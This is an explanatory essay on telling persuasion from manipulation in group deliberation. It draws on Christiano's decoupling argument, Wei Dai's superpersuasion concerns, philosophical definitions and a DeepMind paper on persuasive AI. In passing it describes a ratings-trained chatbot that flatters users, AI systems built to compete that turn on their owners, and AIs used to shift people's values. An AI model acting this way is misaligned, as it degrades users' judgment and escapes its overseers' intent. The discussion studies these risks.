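# Persuasion and manipulation in collective deliberation, and whether they can be separated

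## Why persuasion belongs to both reasoning together and competing

Persuasion is any communication meant to change what someone believes or does. People cannot reason together without it, because most of what anyone knows about a public question comes from other people, and nobody settles a disagreement without trying to change the other side's mind. People also use it to win votes, money and standing at one another's expense. Philosophers, political theorists and, more recently, AI safety researchers have asked whether anyone can separate these two uses.

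Alice and Bob are neighbours whose town is about to vote on closing their street to through traffic. Alice wants it closed. She tells Bob that cars have hit two children on the street in the past six years, that the fire brigade has no objection to the plan, and that most of the neighbours he likes will vote yes. All of this is true, and Bob, who had worried about fire engines, has learned something useful. But Alice chose which facts to mention. She leaves out that both accidents happened before the town put in speed bumps, and she brings up the neighbours because Bob hates to be the odd one out. Bob runs a bakery on the corner that depends on passing drivers. When he answers that the closure will push traffic past the primary school, he raises a point Alice ought to consider, and he also protects his income. Nobody could go through a transcript of this conversation and mark some sentences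 as informing and the rest as steering, because the remark about the accidents does both.

### The vocabulary

Rational persuasion is persuasion by honest reasons and evidence that the listener can examine and reject. Alice's news about the fire brigade is a clear case, since Bob can check it by ringing the station. Deception is deliberately causing a false belief, whether with true statements or false ones. If Alice thinks the speed bumps solved the problem, but mentions the accidents to make Bob believe the street is still dangerous, she deceives him with a true statement. Selective disclosure is saying only true things, chosen so that the listener draws the conclusion the speaker wants. It has no sharp boundary with deception, but an advocate who omits the weak points of a case she sincerely believes may leave her listener with no false belief.

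As a working description, manipulation is influence that bypasses or degrades a person's reasoning, but philosophers dispute the exact definition. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, finds that rational persuasion, deception and coercion do not explain manipulation, singly or in combination, and suspects that it may have no definition. His varied examples include setting an alarm clock ten minutes fast to hurry oneself out of bed, telling a small daughter that dressing quickly will prove she is grown up, and beaming at a grouchy landlord. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) adds guilt trips, nagging and exaggeration, and raises the possibility that a speaker may manipulate merely by selecting which accurate information to present. Alice's list of facts might then count as manipulation even if Bob came away with no false beliefs. The uncertainty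 matters because people judge a vote won by argument differently from one won by trickery. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in politics*, treats manipulation as a form of power and says that distinguishing it from persuasion and coercion is both important and difficult.

When Alice and Bob talk in these ways, they are partly deliberating and partly competing. Deliberating means working out, alone or together, what is true and what we want. Competing means trying to gain money, votes, power or other influence relative to others.

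### Deliberation, competition and decoupling

Paul Christiano, a researcher who works on getting AI systems to do what people want, based an argument on the distinction between deliberation and competition in his 2021 essay *Decoupling deliberation from competition*. In his usage, deliberation includes thinking about what we want, learning about the world, talking with and learning from each other, resolving disagreements, and finding better ways to make further progress. Competition includes making money, racing to build infrastructure, managing political campaigns, running advertisements, and fighting wars.

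Christiano is concerned with what each activity does to the people who engage in it. Under competitive pressure, people become the kind who can win a fight. They delegate to whichever AI is available first and take up whichever ideologies spread best. If they have room to deliberate, they can become who they want to be, delegate to an AI only when they trust its judgment above their own, and hold views because they really believe them. Christiano expects competition to speed up and grow more complex over the next hundred years, as AI systems begin to replace humans and compete on their behalf. He fears that this will derail deliberation.

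Decoupling is his term for arranging things so that the outcome of deliberation does not depend on who is winning the competition. A rough test is to ask what would have happened if the winnings had been distributed differently. Suppose the town closes the street because Alice's side could afford more leaflets. If Bob had been richer, the vote would have gone the other way on the same facts, so the town's judgment was coupled to the neighbours' wealth, even if closing the street was the right decision.

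Alice and Bob could try to remove this dependence through what Christiano calls pausing. They would agree to a truce, work out what they want, settle their differences, and only then resume competing. Christiano does not dismiss this option, but he thinks it would be very hard, because a real pause would have to halt both military conflict and any economic development that could give someone an advantage later. Under decoupling, the competition continues while the parties try to keep its results from affecting their deliberation. Pausing is the special case in which deliberation finishes before competition starts.

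Without AI, people can only slightly decouple thinking from competing. Alice and Bob can compete now and plan to think after the competition ends, or leave the thinking to their descendants. But years of competing change people, so the competition will influence the conclusions Alice eventually reaches.

Christiano thinks AI could make it much easier to separate deliberation from competition if it is intent-aligned, meaning that it tries to do what its operator wants. Alice and Bob would each have such a system compete for them by earning money, fighting if necessary, and keeping them safe. Rohin Shah, in his summary for the Alignment Newsletter, says the systems acquire "flexible influence" for their owners, which the owners can later use for whatever purposes they settle on. Eventually, Alice and Bob could add so little to their AIs' efforts that they would lose nothing by leaving the competition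 to them and spending their own time deliberating. Once they had a clearer idea of what they wanted, they would tell the AIs how to use what they had acquired.

The scheme requires AIs that are competent enough to isolate their owners from the fallout of the competition and that are actually aligned. If they are not aligned, Christiano expects the coupling to get worse than it is today. In his worst case, the best way to compete is to build AI systems that themselves want to compete, and those systems end up competing with the people who built them. Society's values then drift towards whatever goals the most competent AI systems typically pursue. He objects to this whatever those goals are, because he thinks which AI design makes the most money should not settle how people should act under uncertainty and disagreement.

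### Where persuasion falls

Alice and Bob can deliberate behind this shield only if competition happens elsewhere. That is easy to imagine for factories and armies but harder for talk, which appears on both of Christiano's lists. He puts talking to each other under deliberation and running advertisements to persuade people under competition. In an appendix to the essay, he concedes that persuasion often doesn't fit cleanly on either side.

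Christiano gives several reasons why people who want to deliberate well need contact with others. Talking is a fundamental part of reconciling conflicting desires. Alice and Bob want incompatible things from one street, and neither can work out alone what both could live with. Christiano also thinks that being open to influence from the people around us helps us stay sane and become the people and communities we want to be. Other people have experience and knowledge that we lack, and they may think in ways that improve the group's conclusions. Bob, for example, gets up at four to bake, so he knows what the traffic is like before Alice wakes. Finally, evaluating a view can involve hearing the good arguments for it that people who take it seriously have discovered.

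That last reason supports including advocates. If the strongest case for keeping the street open is most likely to come from someone who badly wants it open, then a rule that admitted only disinterested speakers could keep Alice from hearing an argument she needs. On Christiano's account, good deliberation requires exposure to people with a motive to persuade her.

The same contact also worries Christiano, because while Alice and Bob talk, each has a motive to influence the other by filtering what they say, making misleading statements, and playing on the other's fears or biases. One reader thought he had meant to write about people who talk while they compete, but Christiano replied that he had meant what he wrote. Even if Alice and Bob decoupled everything else, their deliberation would involve talking, which would give them a new opportunity to compete. He added that for groups, the line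 between deliberating and competing does not seem crisp. The discussion under the essay also contains a bleaker forecast, in which persuasion becomes so powerful that Alice can no longer tell whether Bob, or the AI he has delegated to, is arguing in good faith. Small communities whose members trust each other could still think together, but mistrust would keep them from passing their insights on to anyone else.

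The possibility of manipulation also gives people a reason to hurry. If Bob might manipulate Alice, she is safer if she is cleverer than he is, but then she could manipulate him. Bob can reason the same way, so both have a motive to become smarter faster, although each would prefer to change slowly if left alone. To get ahead quickly, either might rely on an AI without good grounds to trust it, and Christiano names delegation to unaligned AI as a possible result. The pressure they had handed over to their machines then returns through their own conversation. In larger communities, members can also exploit the group's norms, evade their enforcement, or compete for access to more people's attention, and this effort may leave the group worse off.

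Intent alignment does not address any of this, as Christiano himself says. An AI that tries to do what Bob wants will help him persuade Alice if he wants that, and Alice's AI will do the same for her. Another reader pointed out that aligned systems make persuasion more valuable, because anyone who changes Alice's mind also redirects the AI that acts for her. Beth Barnes makes a similar point in a note before the introduction to her essay *Risks from AI persuasion*. She writes that the bigger danger may be a world that has solved alignment in a narrow sense, but where people still lack the philosophical competence to stop persuasive AIs from damaging their reflection. Christiano suggests that Alice and Bob might deliberate separately for a long time, or agree not to race or manipulate each other, but he expects this to be messy and doubts that full decoupling is possible here.

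How bad this would be depends partly on whether persuasion favors the better argument. In his summary, Shah imagines a world where everyone uses powerful persuasion technology to win others over to their own views, and he finds it bad if a mix of such tools determines humanity's values, "especially if persuasion significantly diverges from truth-seeking". That qualification matters because if the better argument usually persuaded more people, a contest between persuaders would still push opinion roughly in the right direction, and Alice would lose less by listening to people who wanted to win.

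### Wei Dai's part in the argument

Christiano credits most of these concerns to Wei Dai's comments and their conversations. Dai is a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, and he has written about AI safety on the forum LessWrong for years. His interview in Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy* covers AI "superpersuasion", among other topics. Before Christiano's essay appeared, Dai had argued that AI systems could corrupt human values even when neither the system nor its user intended any harm. For example, a system asked for help with a moral question might produce an argument that is wrong but extremely persuasive.

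Another researcher objected that humans can reason explicitly and know something of the limits of their own knowledge, so they should notice when an argument has led them to a strange conclusion. Dai agreed that intuition and explicit reasoning check each other, and that this may protect people from other people much of the time, but he doubted it would protect them from a far stronger persuader. He suggested that cults and conspiracy theories may be cases where even human persuaders have already overcome this protection.

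Dai and Christiano both expect failures of deliberation to do harm, but they differ widely on how much. In the discussion of the 2021 essay, Dai estimated that humanity will lose easily more than 50 per cent of the future's potential value this way. He included cases where people are persuaded by bad ideas and then ask their AIs to lock those ideas in. Christiano guessed a loss of 10 per cent from failures that the wisest people alive could avoid, and a further 10 per cent from harder ones. Both men were guessing without a model, and their figures cover much more than manipulation. Even with his lower figures, Christiano considered the problem comparable in importance to AI alignment, and he guessed that it received ten to a hundred times less investment.

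Dai's argument about deliberate manipulation is more troubling because it does not depend on anybody's estimate. In a world of many AI systems with different owners, each owner has an incentive to use an AI to shift other people's values in a profitable direction, even when the others lose more than the owner gains. Dai thinks the attacker also has the easier technical task. Someone training an AI to manipulate can measure success by whether the target has accepted the new values or begun to act in ways that benefit the manipulator. Someone training an AI to protect Alice needs it to block manipulation but let useful information and discussion through, and Dai finds it unclear how anyone would teach an AI to distinguish them. Alice could cut off all outside contact, even with other humans, who might be repeating what an AI had told them, but she would then lose everything that Christiano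 says deliberation needs from other people.

Three views bear on whether Alice's protector could have a workable rule. Many philosophers hold that manipulation can be recognised by how it works on a person. Others think the message alone cannot show it, since one speaker may say honestly what another says to manipulate. Defenders of adversarial debate doubt that such a sharp separation is desirable, because they regard people who are trying to win as part of good public reasoning. The disagreement also depends on empirical questions: whether what persuades people is accurate, whether a stronger AI persuader gives its owner an advantage that rivals must match, and whether disclosure, prohibitions or protected settings can keep the two uses of persuasion separate.

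## The view that manipulation can be recognised by how it works on a person

An AI that protected Alice from manipulation would have to decide which of Bob's messages to let through. It could judge each message by how it would change her mind. This rule appeals to people who disagree, because Alice and Bob could both accept it in advance without giving up anything they believe about traffic. The AI could not judge messages by their conclusions, because Alice and Bob are still trying to find out whether the street should close. Filtering them by Bob's interest in the result would deprive Alice of some of the best arguments for keeping the street open.

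The best reason to identify manipulation by its method is that only some methods work better when the claim is true. The philosopher Claudia Mills, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, says that a manipulator treats reasons as "causal levers", so a bad reason can serve as well as a good one. If Bob gives Alice an argument she can examine, it convinces her only if it looks sound to her, and if she is a fair judge, sound arguments will succeed more often than poor ones. If he makes her feel guilty about his bakery, the guilt works equally well whether or not the closure would ruin him, so a town that made its decision out of guilt would learn nothing from its debate.

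Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, argue that a definition of manipulation must include something about the process, not just its results. They grant that manipulation usually harms its victim, but someone who manipulates a date with flattery may do no harm. People also lose money and make bad choices when no manipulator is involved, and coercion hurts people too.

Some defenders of "nudges", small changes in presentation that steer people towards better choices, doubt that manipulation can be recognised by its method. A surgeon has to describe an operation somehow, and patients are more likely to agree if she mentions a 90 per cent survival rate than a 10 per cent death rate. Since she can't avoid framing the choice, they argue, it isn't manipulative to frame it on purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia answers with the example of a crowded subway car. Passengers can't help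 bumping into each other, but that doesn't entitle Jones to bump a rival job candidate out of the door to make him late for his interview.

Five cases show how the definitions differ. In Shakespeare's *Othello*, Iago convinces Othello that his wife Desdemona is unfaithful, mostly through hints and a misplaced handkerchief. A health agency prints accurate and frightening photographs of diseased lungs on cigarette packets. Tonya has left an abusive partner and is tempted to go back, so her friend Irving exaggerates the danger to stop her. A politician who does not care about the environment gives voters sound arguments for protecting it, only because she has found that sound arguments persuade them. A chatbot flatters its users, although nobody meant it to and it has no intentions of its own.

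### Going round reason

In *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, Gorin (2014) takes the dominant view to be that manipulation occurs only if someone intentionally bypasses or subverts the rational capacities of the person he wants to influence. Read literally, bypassing means producing behaviour without any input from deliberation. Subliminal advertising would do this if it worked as people imagine, which it almost certainly does not. But on the literal reading even Iago would not count as a manipulator, because he gives Othello material to reason from and Othello draws the inferences himself.

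A looser reading, which counts as manipulation any influence that works by something other than reasons, is far too broad. *Manipulation* (Todd 2013) gives the example of a man who wears cologne on a date, hoping the other person will feel attracted to him without reflecting on why. Few people would call him a manipulator. The lung photographs would also count, at least for smokers who already know the risks, and so would asking a bully to imagine being bullied. Todd suggests that cologne seems innocent because it relies on no special knowledge of the other person's psychology and because both people know that daters do this sort of thing. Neither reason would excuse a persuader who had studied one listener closely and used tactics she had no grounds to expect.

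One way to repair the definition is to count fitting emotions as part of reason. Fear is a fitting response to lung disease, so a photograph that causes this fear engages the smoker's reason. But the definition then needs a way to separate fitting emotions from unfitting ones, and the Stanford Encyclopedia points out that this is close to the question the definition was supposed to answer.

A more promising version of the view is that manipulation damages reasoning. According to Jason Hanna, manipulation (or at least some types of it) involves the intentional use of nonrational means that make the target's deliberation worse. Massimo Renzo says that a manipulator deliberately exploits our capacity to respond to reasons to make us respond badly, which includes getting us to do the right thing for the wrong reason. Both accounts count Iago as a manipulator. They also count Irving as one, because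 Tonya stays away partly because of a danger he invented. They don't count the photographs as manipulative if the fear helps smokers weigh the risk. Both accounts still need to specify which reasons matter, since what would be best for Tonya, what she believes would be best and what she morally ought to do could all be different.

No version of this view counts the politician as manipulative. Her voters hear good arguments, think about them and accept a conclusion that the arguments support. Jongepier and Klenk, who retell the case from Gorin's work, still find it manipulative because she uses the voters purely as instruments. They take it as evidence that manipulation can work through the target's rationality. Someone who wants to protect deliberation might reply that the case shows only a fault in the politician. Her private feelings don't affect whether her arguments are good, and it is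 hard to see what a voter would gain from an AI that blocked those arguments.

### Hidden influence

Other definitions depend on whether the target can detect the influence. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as the use of information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. For them, an influence is covert only if the target is unaware of it and could not easily discover it even if she tried to work out what was affecting her decision. If she sees through the concealment, the manipulator has only attempted to manipulate her.

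This fits Iago, whose scheme would collapse if Othello understood it. It also clearly distinguishes manipulation from both persuasion and coercion. A friend with an argument and a robber with a gun both need their target to see what they are doing, while a manipulator hides it. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, thinks this is the definition's main strength, because manipulation that isn't hidden is hard to tell apart from the other two. If the target knows about the influence and goes along willingly, one has to explain what was wrong with it, and if she goes along unwillingly, it starts to look like coercion.

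Klenk nevertheless rejects the definition, because people also manipulate each other in plain sight. In a case he takes from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, Janice has booked a trip to New York, which her father thinks is dangerous. All weekend he tells her that her parents will be sick with fear, and she feels so guilty that she cancels. In a case from Gorin, a man openly tempts a colleague, a recovering alcoholic, to drink so that she will lose a promotion to him. Klenk adds the case of an online marketer who starts seeing advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows from her job exactly how such targeting works, but she still begins to doubt her decision not to have children.

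Klenk has a second argument for readers who don't share these intuitions. Suppose a car salesman tries to sell a buyer a more expensive model by asking him to picture his colleagues' faces, and the buyer notices the trick. If manipulation must be hidden, the salesman did not manipulate him, even though he would have done the same thing to a less alert customer. Klenk thinks this wrongly makes manipulation depend on the target rather than the manipulator. It suggests that victims who could have spotted a trick are partly at fault, and it makes educating the public look like a complete remedy when manipulators ought to change.

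The simplest reply is that a manipulator need only try to hide the influence, but Susser and his co-authors reject it. Jongepier and Klenk mention two others. The first is to reclassify open pressure as coercion. The second is that a person may know in the abstract that a news feed is influencing her but lose sight of this while she scrolls. The second may explain the marketer's case, but neither seems to explain the case of Janice, whose father did not threaten her and who knew throughout what he was trying to do.

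Other philosophers require only a hidden aim. Radim Belohrad says that a manipulator always presents intentions that differ from the real ones. This definition would count the politician as a manipulator, since she lets voters think she shares their concern. It would miss a teenager who nags for a new phone, because what he wants is obvious.

### Leading someone astray

Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996) offers a definition that covers both hidden and open manipulation. On this definition, a person acts manipulatively when he tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that govern them. Beliefs ought to be true, and people ought to attend to the relevant ones. Desires ought to match what the person thinks she has most reason to do, which is why Satan manipulates when he reminds the fasting Christ that he could turn stones into bread. Emotions ought to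 fit the facts and draw attention to what matters. In one example, Jack and Jill are arguing about whose family to visit for the holidays, and Jack reminds Jill that her employer may soon lay people off. The reminder is true, but he wants to make her anxious so that she will give in.

Noggle finds these methods in *Othello*. Iago's insinuations lead Othello to treat a misplaced handkerchief, which he would normally have ignored, as evidence. Iago directs Othello's attention to beliefs that Iago knows are false. He also makes Othello jealous, which would be appropriate only if Desdemona had been unfaithful. He can do all this without telling an outright lie, so defining manipulation as making false statements would exclude most of what he does.

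Under this definition, no technique is manipulative in itself. If you describe starving children in vivid detail so that I feel as sad as you think their suffering deserves, you have not manipulated me. Noggle calls it therapy when a psychologist uses conditioning to bring a patient's desires into line with the patient's own judgment. Whether an influence is manipulative depends on the direction in which the influencer means to move the other person. The health agency therefore doesn't manipulate smokers by printing its photographs, provided it believes they ought to be that frightened. The politician doesn't manipulate either, but Irving manipulates Tonya, even if he has her interests at heart, because he wants her to believe something he thinks is false.

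The ideals that count are the influencer's own. Noggle models this on lying, since a man who sincerely preaches that the earth is flat is wrong but not a liar. This creates a problem in his own example of a sincere racist who stirs up racial fear. Because the racist thinks the fear is appropriate, he does not manipulate anyone by this definition. Noggle adds that the man may be worse than a manipulator who only pretends to be a racist, and that we can condemn him for his beliefs. But condemning him does not protect his audience, and a fanatic who believed his own warnings could use every device Iago used without counting as a manipulator.

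Hanna and others avoid this result by asking whether the belief or emotion is actually faulty, whatever the influencer thinks. Noggle doubts that anyone can state the standard this requires, because reasonable people disagree about what is relevant and how much anger a situation calls for. The problem is worst in politics, where people argue about those very things. If Alice's AI had to decide how much fear two accidents justify before it could tell whether Bob was playing them down, it would already be taking a side in the dispute about the street.

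Noggle admits that his standard is hard to apply in practice. Suppose Smith makes Jones angry. To know whether Smith acted manipulatively, we would have to know how angry he thinks Jones ought to be, how angry he thinks Jones already is, and what effect he expects his words to have. Noggle concludes that we would do better to teach people to examine their own motives than to blame or punish manipulators. Strangers rarely know enough to judge, and an AI reading a transcript would face the same problem.

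According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Noggle restated his position in a 2025 book. He now describes manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake, and he counts giving in to pressure against one's better judgment as a mistake. The change is meant to make his account cover nagging and peer pressure as well as trickery. Whether pressure works this way is still disputed.

### Not caring whether the listener sees reasons

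Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* objects that accounts like Noggle's mistake a side effect for the manipulator's aim. A fraudster, for example, wants his victim's money, and would be just as happy to get it by giving her a true belief if that worked.

On Klenk's own definition, a manipulator aims to get someone to do, think or feel something by some method, and disregards whether that method reveals to her any reasons she may have to do so. He first called such influence "careless", but changed the word to "indifferent" in *Rethinking Manipulation* (Klenk 2024) because "careless" suggested laziness, whereas a skilled manipulator plans carefully. A manipulator may still care whether the target has good reasons. For example, a parent can be sure that a small child has good reason to go to bed and still choose whatever method gets him there. Klenk counts this as manipulation but suspects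 that it is often permissible.

The same reasoning applies to Irving, who is sure that Tonya has reasons to stay away and picks exaggeration because it works, and to the politician, who uses sound arguments only as long as they win votes. For the cigarette packets, the verdict depends on how the agency chose its photographs. The agency has not manipulated smokers if it wanted to show them what the disease looks like, but it has manipulated them if it tested twenty pictures and printed whichever cut sales the most, without caring whether the picture taught anyone anything. This is true even if both procedures lead to the same packet.

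This is the most thorough account and the broadest. Many campaigns test several messages and run the one that performs best, and on Klenk's definition they manipulate people even when that message happens to be a sound argument. He accepts that the category is broad and may include some coercion, and he doesn't treat the word "manipulation" as a condemnation. But a protector that blocked everything in the category would cut Alice off from a great deal she could use. Klenk lists work still to be done, including how to avoid labelling too much generative AI as manipulative. His first suggestion for applying the definition is to compare the method someone chose with the one they would have chosen if they had aimed to reveal reasons.

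### Accounts without a sharp boundary

Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, and Shlomo Cohen each published a book on manipulation in 2025, and both doubt that the ordinary concept has precise limits. Sunstein had earlier called an action manipulative to the extent that it fails to sufficiently engage or appeal to the target's capacity for reflection and deliberation, which makes manipulation a matter of degree. Under this definition, the politician is not manipulative, because the voters do reflect, and the lung photographs are manipulative to the extent that they frighten people without making them think. Klenk objects that we often have good reason to act or feel without deliberating, so influence that skips deliberation may be harmless. In the 2025 book, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Sunstein proposes a right against manipulation and argues that an approximate definition is enough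 to identify the forms that governments should regulate.

Cohen goes further, arguing that no feature is necessary or sufficient and that cases resemble the clearest examples to varying degrees. A metaphor he calls mechanification, the idea of operating a person like a machine, connects them. People see an influence this way when it has enough of certain features, including an intention to influence mechanically, getting into someone's head, exploiting psychological weaknesses, a lack of transparency, effects the target does not want, and a departure from what one would expect in the situation. Iago's influence has all of these features, an openly printed health warning has few, and the cases of Irving and the chatbot fall somewhere in the middle.

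Cohen also denies that manipulation is typically bad. He counts soothing someone's insecurities to keep a conversation going smoothly as manipulation, and he thinks human cooperation depends on such things. If he is right, Alice's protector could establish that Bob had manipulated her and still not know whether to intervene. Barnhill's suggestion may be more useful at that point. She says that for many practical purposes we can name the feature that prompted the complaint and ask whether influence with that feature is a problem. An AI could tell Alice that Bob had exaggerated a figure, or had brought up his bakery five times, without deciding whether to call it manipulation.

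### Whether manipulation needs someone who intends it

Jongepier and Klenk separate a general requirement, that a manipulator must be able to form intentions, from a specific one, that he must have a particular intention, such as leading someone astray. They illustrate the general requirement with an example from the philosopher Marcia Baron, in which a speaker apologises for having manipulated a friend without realising it. The apology sounds odd because people expect manipulators to know what they are doing. Baron herself, however, requires only that a manipulator wants to get his way and is reckless about how, and he need not be aware of that aim. Kate Manne describes Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents make them feel guilty, though Joan has no conscious wish to do that. Manne thinks Joan may still be manipulating them.

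Software sharpens the question of whether manipulation requires intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the hypothetical example of a program that tries out different content and notifications and keeps whatever makes people buy more, vote a certain way or stay longer. The program may settle on methods we would call manipulation if a person had chosen them. Some philosophers would drop the requirement of intention. Others would keep it and say the program only does something like manipulation, or manipulates in a looser sense. A further option is to hold the designers responsible, because they did not take enough care to prevent this.

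Klenk answered in 2024 by replacing intention with function. A video site's recommender selects the next video because that video will keep people watching, not because it gives them a reason to watch. The flattering chatbot can fit this description. If its makers trained it to earn high ratings and users rated flattery highly, it flatters because flattery earned approval, whether or not the praise was deserved. Klenk can call that manipulation without having to show that anyone intended it.

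If praise dulls a user's judgment but nobody tried to lead her astray, Noggle's 1996 account cannot classify it as manipulation. Hanna and Renzo also include intention in their definitions. This is in tension with the whole approach of recognising manipulation by how it works on a person, because Noggle looks at what the influencer was trying to do, and Klenk at why he chose his method. Of the main accounts, only those based on hidden or bypassed reasoning are chiefly about the listener. The effect on the user's judgment is the same whoever or whatever praised her, so intention seems to matter more for deciding whom to blame than for deciding what to protect her from.

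### Whether the person would still endorse the change

One way to test for manipulation, without first defining or listing manipulative methods, is to tell a person how someone changed her mind and ask whether she still stands by the change. Othello does not, once he learns what Iago did. A smoker who learns that an agency printed the warning photographs to scare him still can, because lung disease is frightening. The test leaves the judgement to the person whose mind was changed.

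Asking whether a person would object if they learned how they were influenced fails as a test when the influence has also altered the judgment they would use to answer. Todd illustrates this with a problem for the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's view that, roughly, people act freely when they act on desires they want to have. Neuroscientists secretly give Jones a desire to rob a store, and then a desire to have that desire. If we asked Jones, he would endorse the robbery wholeheartedly. Todd infers that we should look at a person's history as well as his present attitudes. Ordinary influence can produce a milder version of the same problem. If a man has persuaded his partner that her judgment is unreliable, she may well respond to learning how he did it by asking him whether she should mind.

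The test also passes some cases that look manipulative. Janice knew what her father was doing and may still think she was right to cancel. Tonya may thank Irving for exaggerating. The politician's voters might be annoyed with her but still want clean rivers, although only those who think she manipulated them would count that as a failure of the test. The test can also err in the other direction, since Alice might abandon a sound conclusion out of irritation when she finds that Bob had rehearsed his speech.

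Alice's verdict can also depend on how someone describes the influence to her. "Bob explained what the closure would cost him" and "Bob played on your guilt" could both describe the same conversation, and she might endorse the change in her view after hearing the first but disown it after hearing the second. If she disowns it, that is a useful warning that something went wrong, but her endorsement is weaker evidence that nothing did, particularly if the influence lasted a long time or came from someone she has learned to depend on.

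### Harm in the process and harm in the outcome

Irving's exaggeration had a good outcome, so anyone who objects to it must object to the process. Most philosophers who discuss such cases think there is a presumption against manipulation, which good consequences may outweigh. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests asking whether it would have been better for Irving to keep Tonya safe by honest means. If so, his method was still bad in some way, even though he was right to use it.

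Philosophers disagree about what makes manipulation wrong. Susser and his co-authors say that online manipulation can damage people's economic interests, but that the deeper harm is to their autonomy, their ability to run their own lives. Renzo says that the manipulator turns a person's own reasoning into a tool for someone else's ends, even when the end is her happiness. Sarah Buss finds the appeal to autonomy less convincing. She argues that manipulated people still make their own choices, and that a good deal of courtship involves manipulation that nobody would want to abolish. Sophie Gibert denies that manipulation is a separate kind of wrong. She says that it is wrong only when it infringes some other right.

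El-Sayed and colleagues (2024), a group largely from Google DeepMind, applied the distinction to AI in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*. They thought existing safeguards concentrated on harmful outcomes, such as a user losing money or injuring herself, and did too little about harm in the process of persuasion. Generative AI makes the process more important, in their view, because it can respond to the user and keep a conversation going for a long time.

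The paper divides persuasive AI into two kinds. Rationally persuasive systems rely on relevant facts, sound reasoning or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulative systems exploit cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresent information. The paper maps the harms that can follow, which may be economic, physical, environmental, psychological, sociocultural or political, or may affect privacy or autonomy. It also maps the mechanisms that contribute to these harms, including building trust and rapport, seeming human, tailoring messages to users, deceiving them, and altering the choices they are given. Developers can look for these mechanisms before anyone is harmed. The paper proposes, for example, using a language model to classify manipulative text, and red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke the bad behaviour.

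The definition draws on both the bypassing and the trickery accounts, and it does not depend on intention. It can therefore count the flattering chatbot as manipulative, if flattery exploits a bias, and it does not count an AI version of the politician as manipulative. But believing one's doctor is also a mental shortcut, and often a wise one, so a developer still has to decide which uses of a shortcut take advantage of the person and which serve her.

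### Where the accounts agree

Most of these philosophers have not ruled on all five cases, so the table gives the verdicts that their definitions imply.

| Account | Iago | Lung photographs | Irving | The politician | The chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing or damaging reason | Yes | No, unless all nonrational influence counts | Yes | No | Only if intention is unnecessary |
| Hidden influence: Susser and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes, if Tonya doesn't see through him | No | Yes, if the user doesn't notice |
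| Faulty mental states: Noggle | Yes | No, if the agency thinks the fear is apt | Yes | No | No |
| Indifference to revealing reasons: Klenk | Yes | Depends how the agency chose them | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Too little reflection: Sunstein's earlier wording | Yes | To some extent | Yes | No | Probably |
| Resemblance to clear cases: Cohen | Clearly | Barely | Partly | Barely | Partly |

Iago is a manipulator on every account, and Irving is on nearly all of them. Disagreements about Irving are mostly about whether he was justified. On most accounts the photographs are acceptable so long as they are accurate and the agency wanted smokers to understand the danger. The accounts therefore agree a fair amount, even though manipulation has no settled definition. Their agreement covers much of what Alice would want from a protector, which is some defence against invented dangers and planted suspicions,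 and no interference with bad news that is true.

The cases of the politician and the chatbot remain contested, and they matter most for AI. If a company trained a system purely to persuade, and found that accurate arguments persuaded best, the system would closely resemble the politician. Klenk would call it manipulative, but almost everyone else in the table would not. If the same training favoured flattery, the system would be the chatbot, and nobody would count as a manipulator under Noggle's 1996 definition.

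## The view that the message alone cannot show whether it manipulates

Several of these definitions depend on what Bob believes or why he chose his method, and his words need not reveal either.

Suppose Bob tells Alice that closing a street hurts its shops, and sends her four studies that found this. The studies are real and he describes them accurately. But he has read ten, and he leaves out the six that point the other way because they would weaken his case. A retired town planner at the far end of the street, who doesn't mind how the vote goes, could send Alice the same four studies in the same words, because they were the only ones she had come across. The argument runs:

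1. An honest adviser and a strategist can send the same true words.
2. What separates them is what each left out, and why.
3. The listener sees neither the omissions nor the reasons for them.
4. So no inspection of the message can settle whether it manipulates.

The argument is hard to fault. A test that takes only the words as its input must give the same result for Bob and the planner, so it will be wrong about one of them. But the argument covers only people who steer by choosing among true things to say, since threats appear in a transcript, and so do exaggerations that Alice can check. Alice can also still look beyond the message, for instance at a library catalogue or at Bob's past behaviour.

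The weakest point is the claim that omissions and motives separate manipulation from persuasion. Someone who judges manipulation only by how it works on the listener could reply that Bob and the planner do the same thing to Alice, so both should be judged the same way. That position is consistent, but it doesn't help Alice decide how far to trust the four studies, because that depends on who chose them.

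The listener also can't treat every omission as suspect. Speaking takes time, so even someone who only wants the group to reach the right answer will tend to give the evidence for their own current view and leave out the rest unless somebody asks. Selection can also help the listener. *Persuasion through Selective Disclosure* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Ottaviani, 2019) models firms and political campaigners who learn what their audience cares about and choose what to disclose based on that, and finds that both sides can benefit.

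### What a listener can infer from four studies out of ten

Suppose a study of this kind has a two in three chance of supporting Bob's claim if the claim is true, and a one in three chance if it is false. Each supporting study then doubles the odds that he is right, and each opposing study halves them. Alice starts at even odds. The four supporting studies Bob sends her raise the odds to 16 to 1, or 94 per cent. The six opposing studies he left out would lower them to 1 to 4, or 20 per cent. Bob has made her nearly certain of a claim that the ten studies together count against, without saying anything false.

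This works only if Alice doesn't think about what is missing. If she knows that there are ten studies, that Bob has read them all and that he would have shown her every one that helped him, she can infer that the other six oppose his claim. She ends up at 20 per cent, just as if she had read all ten.

If she doesn't know how many studies exist, her conclusion depends on how many she thinks there are. Suppose she thinks four and ten are equally likely, and assumes that Bob would show her all the studies that support the claim and no others. If only four exist, the chance that all four support the claim is about 19.8 per cent if it is true and 1.2 per cent if it is false. If ten exist, the chance that exactly four support it is about 5.7 per cent if it is true and 22.8 per cent if it is false. The averages are 12.7 per cent if the claim is true and 12.0 per cent if it is false, so what Bob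 sent her raises her confidence in the claim only from 50 to 51 per cent.

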